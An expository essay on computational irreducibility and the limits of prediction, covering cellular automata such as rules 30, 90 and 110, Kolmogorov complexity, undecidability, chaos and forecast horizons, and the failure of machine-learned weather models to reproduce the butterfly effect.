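# Computational irreducibility and the limits of prediction in biological and social systems

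## Three different reasons a system can be hard to predict

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its result in substantially fewer steps than the process takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram formulated the idea in the early 1980s while studying very simple systems on a computer. Other researchers have since applied it to ecosystems and human societies to explain why forecasts of them often fall short. Irreducibility is one of several obstacles to prediction, and people can easily blame it for failures that have another cause.

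Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, in *More complex complexity*, introduce the idea by contrasting the Earth's orbit with a forest. Astronomers can calculate how sunlight will fall on the Earth at a distant date because a model of the orbit gives the planet's position on that date without the positions in between. Nobody has such a shortcut for the detailed state of a forest. Whether a tree grows depends on which neighbours shade it, compete with it and drop seeds around it, and those neighbours depend on their own neighbours. One apparently has to follow the trees through all fifty years to learn where each will stand fifty years from now.

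The clean formula for a planet's motion applies to an idealised planet alone with its sun. As Wolfram recounts in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), mathematicians showed around 1890 that ordinary algebraic functions and integrals cannot solve the general problem of three bodies pulling on one another. A forester's forecast may also go wrong for reasons unrelated to computation, such as not knowing where every seed is. The different reasons for unpredictability are easier to separate in a system small enough to be known completely.

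### Cellular automata and rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all change together in discrete steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. In rule 30 the cells form a single row and are either black (1) or white (0). *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) gives the rule as a formula:

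new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR yields 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR when exactly one is. (The number 30 is a code: list the eight possible neighbourhoods from 111 down to 000, and the outcomes read 00011110, which is 30 in binary.) A single black cell on a white row develops like this:

```
step 0:         1
step 1:       1 1 1
step 2:     1 1 0 0 1
step 3:   1 1 0 1 1 1 1
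step 4: 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The three cells above the middle cell of step 2 are 1, 1 and 1, so the formula gives 1 XOR (1 OR 1), which is 0. The three cells above the right end of the same row are 1, 0 and 0, so the formula gives 1 XOR (0 OR 0), which is 1.

The column under the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and never settles into an evident pattern. Wolfram counts 500,768 black cells among its first million. He ran statistical tests on those cells and found no meaningful departure from randomness.

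Rule 60, a close relative, behaves quite differently. It makes each new cell the XOR of the cell's previous value and its left neighbour's, and from one black cell it draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) uses a theorem of the mathematician Édouard Lucas that gives the colour of any cell in this pattern without computing the rows before it. The cell k places to the right of the start is black at step t exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is matched by a 1 in the same place in t. For example, step 1000 is 1111101000 in binary. The number 8 is 1000 in binary, and its single 1 has a match, so cell 8 is black at that step. The number 4 is 100 in binary, and its 1 has no match, so cell 4 is white.

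Nobody has found anything comparable for the centre column of rule 30. Running the rule for n steps takes on the order of n² cell updates. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column, one of which is whether finding the nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. That question was still open in September 2026, when *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) presented quick ways to evaluate parts of the pattern but no lower limit on the work needed to find a centre cell.

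Those quick parts show that irreducibility need not cover a whole system. The second cell from the right-hand edge alternates, as the rows above show. The eighth repeats every 32 steps, and Nersissian's formula gives its colour at any step from three short comparisons of binary digits. But the periods grow without limit further inward, and the centre column lies one cell further from the edge at every step, so no single one of these formulas can give the whole column.

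### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram dates his first description of computational irreducibility to a 1984 article for *Scientific American*. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) gives the argument. It treats a physical process as a computation that turns an initial state into a later one. A physicist can find a shortcut to the later state if the physicist's calculation is more sophisticated than any the process can perform. But some systems are universal computers, able to imitate any other computer when given the right starting state, and Wolfram expects no physical device to be more powerful than that. If he is right, no general method can predict what such a system will do faster than the system does it.

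The argument so far covers systems that can act as computers. The paper also makes a bolder claim, that such systems may well be common: "Computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule". In his 2002 book, Wolfram says there is no way to predict an irreducible system's behaviour except by going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. Even when the underlying rules are extremely simple and can be discovered, working out what follows from them can take irreducible effort.

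The bolder part is a conjecture, and Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, describe it as one. The 1985 paper says that most chaotic automata "are expected to be" irreducible, and the book that many of its systems are "no doubt" so. Mathematicians can prove that large shortcuts are absent for certain idealised machines, but nobody has done it for rule 30, let alone for a forest. A long failure to find a shortcut is some evidence, though the digits of π give reason for caution. Until the 1990s, as Wolfram himself relates, people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit without all the earlier ones, and in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way. (By Wolfram's account it still takes effort at least proportional to n, so skipping the intermediate results is not always the same as saving work.)

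Irreducibility concerns the number of steps a computation needs, but it is commonly misread as a limit on how fast those steps can be run. Beckage and colleagues write that an irreducible system must evolve "on its own time scale" before anyone can know its state, which is too strong. A computer that had the rules and the starting state of a forest, and ran through the same steps a million times faster, would give the answer decades early. Another common misreading is to apply the idea to a single answer. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of the centre column, so anyone can look up the five-hundred-millionth. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for any one finite result just prints it, so it only makes sense to ask about a shortcut for a method that has to work for every n.

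### No short description

A system may also resist prediction because there is too much to write down. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a string of symbols s and a universal computer U, Zwirn and Delahaye write it as

K(s) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = s

K(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string s. Switching to another universal computer changes K(s) by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every string, because a program of fixed length can translate any program for one computer into a program for the other. "Write 01 a thousand times" is far shorter than the two thousand digits it produces, so that string has low complexity. If a string has no regularity, its shortest program is "print" followed by the string itself, and the string is called incompressible.

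Almost no binary string can be produced by a program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k digits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵖ has a program more than p digits shorter than itself. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times and records each result as a binary digit, the chance that any program more than ten digits shorter than the record will reproduce it is below one in a thousand.

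The list of tosses and the centre column of rule 30 look alike statistically, but they are hard in opposite ways. Wolfram prints a program for the column that is fewer than a hundred characters long. Given any n, it produces the first n cells, so even a million cells have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. But the program is slow because it works through every row. No short program produces the tosses, but finding the 700,000th takes no calculation because it can be read from the list. Wolfram calls incompressible information "rather different" from computational irreducibility.

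The old dispute over whether the column is random is therefore about definitions. The column passes tests that look for patterns, but a simple procedure generates it, so it is not random under any definition that excludes such sequences.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object exactly. A forecaster usually needs less than an exact copy, so a compact model may be enough. A compact model is a description much smaller than the system that still predicts what the forecaster wants to know. For the million tosses, "independent tosses of a fair coin" is a compact model. It doesn't reproduce the list, but it predicts about 500,000 heads, with roughly a one in twenty chance of being off by more than 1,000. Conversely, a small description can still have to be run step by step to get a prediction, as with the program for rule 30.

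### Missing information, and irreducible error

The remaining reason is that we may not know the system's present state. According to Wolfram, chaos theory had already shown that complete predictions require a system's complete initial conditions as well as its rules. Irreducibility is a different obstacle because it can persist even when we have all this information.

A system can also be hard to predict even when there is an exact shortcut for computing its future. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole-number part. Multiplying the starting number by 2ⁿ and dropping the whole-number part gives the state after n steps directly. But each doubling removes the leading binary digit, so someone who measured the starting number to twenty binary digits knows nothing about the state after twenty steps.

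Statisticians have a name for the damage that missing information does, and unfortunately the name is irreducible error. It means the error that the best possible predictor would still make from a stated set of inputs. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f for any method of predicting Y from X. The average squared error then splits in two:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²] + E[Var(Y|X)]

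Here E stands for an average, and E[Y|X] is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. The first term on the right measures how far the method falls short of the best one, and better methods or more computation can bring it to zero. The last term, called the irreducible error, is the spread of outcomes among cases with identical inputs. No method can reduce it, because f depends only on X. The only way to lower it is to change X, usually by measuring more variables.

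Rule 30 shows that unpredictability caused by an unknown starting state has little to do with computational irreducibility. Suppose the starting row consists of fair coin tosses that the forecaster has not seen. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that every later cell is then black with probability exactly one half. The paper's proof relies on a lemma that is false as worded, since a coin combined by XOR with itself always gives 0, but the result is right. A cell at step t depends on 2t + 1 cells of the starting row. Flipping the leftmost of these always flips the later cell, because the XOR in the rule carries the change down row by row. The possible starting rows therefore form pairs in which one row makes the cell black and the other makes it white. A forecaster who has not seen the starting row will be wrong half the time, regardless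 of computing power.

If the forecaster can see those 2t + 1 cells, the irreducible error drops to zero, because the cells determine the outcome. The extra data does not reduce the work of computing that outcome, for which nobody knows a general shortcut.

### What counts as a prediction

So far "prediction" has mostly meant predicting a system's exact state, which is the most demanding kind. A prediction can also give a probability, an average or a bound, and these may be easy to find even when the exact state is hard to predict.

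If coin tosses set the starting row, we can give a probability for rule 30 without any simulation. We can also forecast an average, such as the share of black cells in the centre column. Wolfram reports 500,025,038 black cells in the first billion, so "about half" looks like a very safe forecast for the next billion, although nobody has proved that the share tends to exactly one half, which is another of the prize questions. Bounds are easier still to find. After n steps from a single black cell, no black cell can lie more than n places from the start. If the row closes into a ring of n cells, the pattern must begin repeating within 2ⁿ steps, because the ring has only 2ⁿ possible states.

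Physics often relies on such substitutions. In an example from Beckage and colleagues, following every molecule in a gas may well be irreducible work, but the ideal gas law relates temperature and pressure in one line. They define irreducibility as the absence of simplifying models that reproduce future states "without information loss", and add that prediction remains possible if some loss is acceptable. Their claim about the forest therefore concerns its detailed state, tree by tree. Wolfram also grants, in the last sentence of his 1985 paper on what physics may never be able to calculate, that simpler questions about the same systems may still have answers.

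## Why some processes cannot be computed faster than they run

### A shortcut that works, and why it fails for rule 30

In the cellular automaton called rule 90, each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours. Write a(i) for the cell at position i. Two steps of the rule then come to

[a(i−2) XOR a(i)] XOR [a(i) XOR a(i+2)] = a(i−2) XOR a(i+2)

The cell a(i) appears twice and cancels, because any value XORed with itself is 0. So two steps of rule 90 equal one step of the same rule with neighbours at distance 2. Two of these double steps likewise equal one step with neighbours at distance 4, and in general 2ᵏ steps equal one XOR of the two cells at distance 2ᵏ.

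Seven jumps are enough to reach step 1,000,000, because 1,000,000 is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64) and each power takes one jump. Starting from a single black cell, the final row is about two million cells wide, so the seven jumps take at most about 14 million operations, compared with about a trillion for running the rule row by row.

The trick works because rule 90 is linear. Combining two starting rows by XOR and then running the rule gives the same row as running the rule on each and then combining the results. Rule 30 is not linear because it uses OR. If one row has only the centre cell black and another has only the cell to its right black, each produces a black centre cell at the next step. Combining those results gives a white centre cell, since 1 XOR 1 is 0. But combining the starting rows first gives a row with both cells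 black, and running rule 30 on it gives a black centre cell, since 1 OR 1 is 1.

We can also see the damage by writing rule 30 with XOR and AND alone:

new cell = left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right)

The formula for one step of rule 30 has four terms. If we substitute it into itself to cover two steps and cancel where we can, ten terms remain, some of them products of three cells. Rule 90 needs only two terms for two steps, and only two for any 2ᵏ steps. Nobody knows how to keep the formula for rule 30 short as the number of steps grows.

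### Theorems about every possible program

To prove that no shortcut exists, one has to rule out every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists reason about all possible programs using the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine when given its description.

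Alan Turing's 1936 work led to the best-known result of this kind, the undecidability of the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then we could write a program D that reads another program's text, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H works for every program.

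This proof relies on no unproven conjecture, but it assumes unlimited memory and defines a "method" as anything a Turing machine can carry out. It concerns whether a program ever stops. Running a program for a million steps is enough to find out whether it stops within that limit. No general method can solve an undecidable question, but the state of an irreducible process at a given step can always be computed, though not quickly.

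The time hierarchy theorem applies the argument above to speed. In its proof, D runs the other program for a limited time and then gives a different answer, so no program that finishes within the limit can do what D does. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in any fixed multiple of n² steps, and that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n. A general-purpose accelerator for computation is therefore impossible, which firmly supports the central step of Wolfram's 1985 argument. But the proof constructs its slow problems specifically to defeat every faster program, and it offers no way to tell whether rule 30 is among them.

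### Rule 110 as a computer

Matthew Cook tied these abstract results to a particular automaton by proving that rule 110 is universal. In rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Cook's proof in two parts. One part shows that a universal cyclic tag system exists. A cyclic tag system holds a string of 0s and 1s and loops through a list of words. At each step it deletes the first digit of the string and, if that digit was a 1, adds the current word to the end. The other part shows that rule 110 can imitate a large class of cyclic tag systems, including a universal one.

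The theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but it requires a very special starting row. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, encodes the Turing machine and its tape using three patterns, with one in the center, one repeating forever to the left and one repeating forever to the right. The automaton also has no way to halt, as *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out, so the user has to decide what counts as the end of a computation.

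A system can be universal and still allow shortcuts, because it may simulate other machines slowly. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes an automaton that takes nᵏ steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine, because a particle inside it has to move back and forth between simulated steps. If k is 2, the automaton takes a million steps to simulate a thousand, so running the Turing machine directly gives the same answer in a thousandth of the steps.

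Researchers at first assumed that rule 110 needed exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it simulates. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that it needs only polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the Turing machine's. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports an improved bound on the order of t² log t steps for t steps of the machine. For a machine that stops after a thousand steps, that allows rule 110 about ten million steps, up to a constant factor. Even this bound therefore leaves room for a shortcut on the rows that encode a Turing machine.

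Neary and Woods also showed that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A method for predicting rule 110 extremely quickly on many processors would therefore work for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

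### Why more processors may not help

Total work differs from elapsed time. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but half a million processors can finish in twenty rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on.

Rule 110 seems to resist being computed faster than it runs. With one processor per cell, a computer can produce each row in a single round and reach row n after n rounds. Adding processors doesn't speed up this method, because row 500 can't be computed until row 499 is finished. The extra processors could instead prepare a table of every possible outcome, but a cell's state after 100 steps can depend on 201 starting cells, so the table would need 2²⁰¹ entries, which is more than 10⁶⁰.

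Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many practical problems are inherently serial. They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it in a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size, and inherently serial otherwise. They hypothesize that the evolution of cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decision problems and mathematical question answering are all inherently serial.

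The evidence is strongest for cellular automata and gets weaker for mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematics, in that order. Predicting rule 110 and several other cellular automata is P-complete. For mechanics, Liu and colleagues cite designs for computers made of colliding billiard balls, which imply that predicting such collisions is in general as hard as predicting a computer. For sequential decisions, they prove a theorem about decision problems they constructed for the purpose. For mathematics, they observe that a school exercise can be laid out as a network of sums and products, each depending on earlier ones, and that evaluating such networks is P-complete in general. This makes it plausible that some mathematical questions are serial, but it is weak evidence about typical ones.

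The difference between rules 90 and 30 also appears in their account of neural networks. A recurrent network updates its internal state nonlinearly with each piece of text, so it has to read the pieces in order. A state-space model updates its state linearly, which lets a computer skip ahead, as with rule 90. For the same reason, one pass through such a model cannot solve inherently serial problems in general.

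The classification assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven. Liu and colleagues state two further limits. Their arguments concern worst cases, so a parallel method may still handle most instances that arise in practice. Protein folding, for example, is a hard problem with many easy instances. A parallel method may also produce an approximate answer that is good enough to use. Both exceptions matter for biological and social forecasting, which seldom requires an exact answer.

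The paper describes finding a cell of rule 110 as requiring every step in sequence, "without shortcuts", which is a stronger claim than its definitions support. A method that could reach step n in √n rounds would need only a thousand rounds for the millionth step. The problem would still be inherently serial by the paper's definition, because √n grows faster than any power of log n.

### A formal definition

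The results so far leave irreducibility undefined. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that captures two intuitions: that nobody can reach the nth state sooner than the process does, and that anyone who reaches it must pass through the earlier states. One can hold without the other, as with the digits of π.

Zwirn and Delahaye define computational irreducibility without requiring a program to pass through exactly the same states as the automaton, because a program that computed a slightly altered version of every row and corrected only the last would not be a shortcut. They start from programs that write out all the rows of an automaton in order, and call the fastest of these efficient. Another program counts as an approximation if it produces, in order, intermediate results r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and a short calculation can turn each rᵢ into row i. The calculation is short if it takes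 much less than the average time the efficient program spends on a row. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes its nth row, for all n, is an approximation.

They then prove that no program can beat the efficient one on an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. Because the automaton is irreducible, any program that computes the nth row passes through the intermediate results. Adding the short calculation after each of these results turns it into a program that writes out every row, with almost no extra computation. This expanded program cannot be faster than the efficient one, so the original cannot be faster by more than a constant factor.

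The theorem is sound but conditional, and Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether any explicit object satisfies the definition. Their candidates include rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ. The last looks like a poor choice, because one can find a power of 2 by squaring a smaller power, which skips many of the values in between. Zwirn (2013) makes this point about powers of 3 in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*.

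Zwirn's later paper also revises the definition. A function that is irreducible at odd n and always equals 1 at even n is trivial half the time but still seems irreducible in some way, so he separates "strongly" irreducible functions, which allow no shortcut for any n, from those that allow none for infinitely many n. He also has to assume that a fastest program exists, up to a constant factor. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that this isn't true of some artificial problems, where for every program there is another that is much faster. One of Zwirn's new candidates for an irreducible function counts how many of the first n starting patterns of the Game of Life (a cellular automaton on a grid) are still alive after n steps. It is hard to imagine doing this without running the patterns, but he says that a rigorous proof "remains to be found".

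### How far the theorems reach

Some speed-up is always possible. By the linear speed-up theorem, which Zwirn and Delahaye cite, we can replace any Turing machine with one that takes a hundredth or a millionth of the steps, plus the time to read the input. The usual method is to pack many symbols into one. We can speed up rule 30 in much the same way, using a table that gives, for each pattern of 24 neighbouring cells, the states of the middle eight cells eight steps later. The table has about 17 million entries, and each lookup replaces 64 cell updates.

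So a computation never literally needs as many steps as the process. Irreducibility has to be about how the work grows with n, and definitions of it ignore constant factors. Those factors still matter to a forecaster, as with the forest simulated at a million times its own speed.

The number of steps also depends on the machine. Checking whether a word of length n is a palindrome takes on the order of n² steps on a Turing machine with one tape and n steps on one with two. Zwirn and Delahaye's method of running a cellular automaton takes n³ steps on one tape and n² on two. Extra tapes can reduce the number of steps to about its square root at most, but the saving that rule 90 allows, from n² to n, is no bigger. A claim that a process is irreducible therefore has to specify the machine.

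More seriously, nobody has proved any natural system irreducible. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, observe that Wolfram doesn't seem to settle whether his principle means that no shortcut exists or only that none is known, and they favour the second reading. The present evidence on cells and societies can support only the claim that no shortcut is known. Nobody has an exact rule for either, so there isn't yet a precise statement to prove.

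Universality is weak evidence that a system is usually hard to predict, because it concerns only what the system can do from some starting states. An office computer is universal apart from its limited memory, yet most of what it does is easy to predict. Similarly, Cook's theorem shows that rule 110 carries out hard computations from certain carefully prepared rows, but it does not establish how hard the rule is to predict from an ordinary row.

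A recent result may seem to bring universality closer to ordinary conditions. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) assigned three rules to the cells of a row in repeating order. Each rule soon settles into a frozen or oscillating pattern when used alone. Together they reproduce rule 110 exactly if one writes each white cell as 100 and each black cell as 000, and runs three steps of the mixture for each step of rule 110. When Noronha started the mixture from random rows of at least 256 cells, between 91% and 100% of runs ended up following rule 110 throughout.

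This shows that a system made entirely of trivial parts can be universal, and that it may need little preparation to become so. But the random runs begin following rule 110 from an arbitrary row rather than one of Cook's encoded programs, so the experiment doesn't show that they compute anything or that they are hard to predict.

### Can irreducibility explain agency?

Azadi (2025) argues in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that any truly autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside, because some questions about its future are undecidable, and that living things are irreducible for this reason.

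Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states that don't depend only on its present inputs, chooses actions partly on the basis of those states, and can sense and change its surroundings. Even a thermostat that remembers when it last switched the heating seems to qualify, though its behavior can be predicted without waiting to observe it. To derive undecidability from this definition, Azadi first argues that autonomous agents are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation.

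The thermostat obviously can't perform every computation, and the theorem excludes it by adding the condition that an agent must be able to achieve arbitrary goals. In Azadi's proof, one such goal is to reach the state in which a universal Turing machine accepts its input. An agent that can achieve every goal like this can, by assumption, perform every computation, so the added condition already contains most of the conclusion. Azadi also constructs a suitable agent by choosing its internal rules to match those of the Turing machine. At best this shows that some autonomous agents are universal, but Azadi needs to show that all of them are.

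If an agent is universal, Turing's theorem implies that some questions about it are undecidable, but this does not make it irreducible. Azadi supposes that a system with an undecidable property has a shortcut, and points out that one could use it to check the system's state at step 1, step 2 and so on until the property appears. But if the property never appears, the checking never ends. Running the system performs the same check more slowly, so the shortcut does not contradict undecidability. The deliberately slowed automaton described earlier is a counterexample: if the machine it imitates is universal, some questions about its future are undecidable, yet it has a large shortcut.

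Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility is also flawed, because it uses the length of a program to measure how much computation a process needs. It requires the shortest program that turns a process's input into its output to be about as long as the process's running time. But the process is itself such a program, and its length stays the same however long it runs. Only processes whose running time stays below some fixed limit can therefore meet the definition. This excludes rule 110, whose irreducibility Azadi treats as established.

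Azadi extends the argument to biology through "organic codes", such as the genetic code, which link two sets of molecules by rules that physics alone doesn't determine. He concludes that any organism with several interacting codes is irreducible. He relies on the same theorems and also assumes that codes which could support universal computation actually do so in the organism. He lists empirical verification as a significant challenge. The paper therefore gives no independent reason to think that a cell or an animal is irreducible.

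## How small errors of measurement limit the length of a forecast

Even when the computation is easy, a forecast can fail because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. A small measurement error stays small in some systems, but in others it grows until the forecast is useless.

The doubling rule described earlier (double a number, drop the whole-number part) also doubles small errors at each step. Two starting numbers a millionth apart are two millionths apart after one step and about half a unit apart after nineteen. Mathematicians call this exponential growth in the gap between nearly identical starting states "sensitive dependence on initial conditions." A system is chaotic if it has this sensitivity, follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle.

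### The horizon formula

Write δ for the error in the initial measurement and λ for the rate at which errors grow. After a time t the error is about δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ, dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the length of the forecast:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The growth rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is an average over the system's states, so a particular forecast may last somewhat longer or shorter than the formula predicts. For the doubling rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. With δ at one millionth and Δ at one half, the formula gives the nineteen steps found above.

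If Δ is as large as the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than knowing how the system usually behaves. The formula is only approximate for a Δ this large, because errors grow more slowly as they approach that size.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, uses an idealised pinball table to examine how many bounces ahead anyone can predict a ball's path. Three round discs of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, each at least L = 5 cm from the others. The ball moves between them without friction and bounces off them perfectly.

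Suppose the ball's line of travel passes the centre of a disc at a distance b. It strikes the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If we have misjudged b by a small amount db, we have misjudged the angle by

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next disc, the error in its position is at least

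2L dθ = (2L/R) × db / cos θ

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball expected to hit the centre of the next disc may miss it.

If each bounce multiplies the error by five, a thousandfold better measurement would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, because 5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125. Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that, in general, the length of a forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurement. Each tenfold improvement lengthens the forecast by the same amount, (ln 10)/λ, however good the measurement already was.

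AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the limit quantum mechanics sets on precision, and concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces. That limit is far too coarse for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would give about 22 bounces. The correction changes the precision by a factor of ten million but adds only ten bounces, so the argument still holds. Predicting 24 bounces, twice the original number, would take a precision of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ m, which quantum mechanics rules out.

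None of this difficulty is computational, since each bounce is only a short exercise in geometry.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

If errors in a chaotic system grow at a fixed rate, better measurement can extend the forecast without limit. Each halving of the initial error adds the same amount of time, though each is harder to achieve than the last. The atmosphere seems to be harder to predict than such a system. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each halving adds less time than the one before.

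Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how small errors are thought to limit a weather forecast. Tiny errors grow extremely fast where moist air is rising and forming clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast puts the clouds in the wrong places. Waves in the air then spread the errors outwards. The errors finally grow to the size of whole weather systems, and after about two weeks the forecast can't predict even the largest patterns. Selz and Craig reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this faster process, though many people use it for any sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

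An example with made-up numbers shows why measuring ever finer weather patterns can't extend a forecast indefinitely. Suppose errors in the largest patterns take 7 days to ruin a forecast, errors in patterns half that size take 3.5 days to reach the largest ones, and each further halving of size also halves the time errors take to reach the next size up. Measuring ever finer patterns then gains the forecaster 7 days, then 3.5, then 1.75 and so on, and the total never exceeds 14 days.

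Researchers estimate the limit by running a detailed model twice from nearly identical states and tracking how the two runs separate, since they can't rerun the real atmosphere. In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used models with grid spacings of 9 km and 3 km. They estimated that skilful day-to-day forecasts are currently limited to around 10 days, and that cutting the error in the starting state to a tenth would extend this by up to 5 days. Kerry Emanuel, a co-author, told Penn State that the horizon is "around two weeks". Vonich and Hakim, in a paper discussed below, list other experiments of this kind that give limits of 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

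Cutting the starting error to a tenth of today's would add five days to a forecast, but a second tenfold cut may add little. Selz and Craig report that the butterfly effect dominates error growth once the starting error falls to about a tenth of today's, so errors would no longer grow at the same rate. Today's starting errors are too large for the effect to matter much on average.

### What machine-learned models have added

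Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on common measures of accuracy. They use a tiny fraction of the computation, so they would seem to make the limit on forecast length easier to study. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested one of them, Pangu-Weather, against a physics-based model, ICON. They started both models from the weather of 26 June 2021, first with initial errors as large as those in current forecasts and then with errors a thousand times smaller.

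The two models broadly agreed when the errors were as large as today's. When the errors were tiny, ICON's forecasts separated very quickly at first, as the theory predicts, but Pangu-Weather's separated at almost the same slow rate as with the larger errors. After three days, the energy of the differences between Pangu-Weather's forecasts was about 100,000 times too small. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather alone would conclude that better measurement could extend forecasts without limit.

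The 2026 follow-up tested six machine-learned models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth of small errors. In the others, the fast growth came from numerical noise, which in some cases vanished when Selz and Craig ran the same model on a different kind of processor.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts and concluded that these too struggle to reproduce the fast early growth. The evidence is limited because, at the small scales where fast growth should appear, three of the four models began with differences between forecasts that were already too large to grow further. Only a version of NeuralGCM began with small differences, and it failed to amplify them.

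Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which replaces many small parts with fewer large ones and loses detail. The weather records used for training leave out small, fast motions, so the networks never learn how tiny errors grow so quickly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network of the same design given the full data behaved much more like the true system, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

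The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that forecast in steps of 24 hours or as little as one hour. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version shows something like the butterfly effect and is useful for only 2.0 days. So slow error growth helps the models forecast the weather, but it is poor evidence about the atmosphere itself.

### Forecasts corrected with hindsight

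Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, another machine-learned model, to make forecasts from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020. They then repeatedly adjusted each starting state to reduce the forecast's error against the weather that followed. The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33.

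To find the starting state, the method needs the later weather, which is what a forecaster wants to know. With the doubling rule, we can likewise recover the first thirty binary digits of the starting number exactly, by watching thirty steps and noting each time whether the number is above or below one half. Running the rule from those digits would reproduce everything we saw, but we would have had to wait thirty steps to find them.

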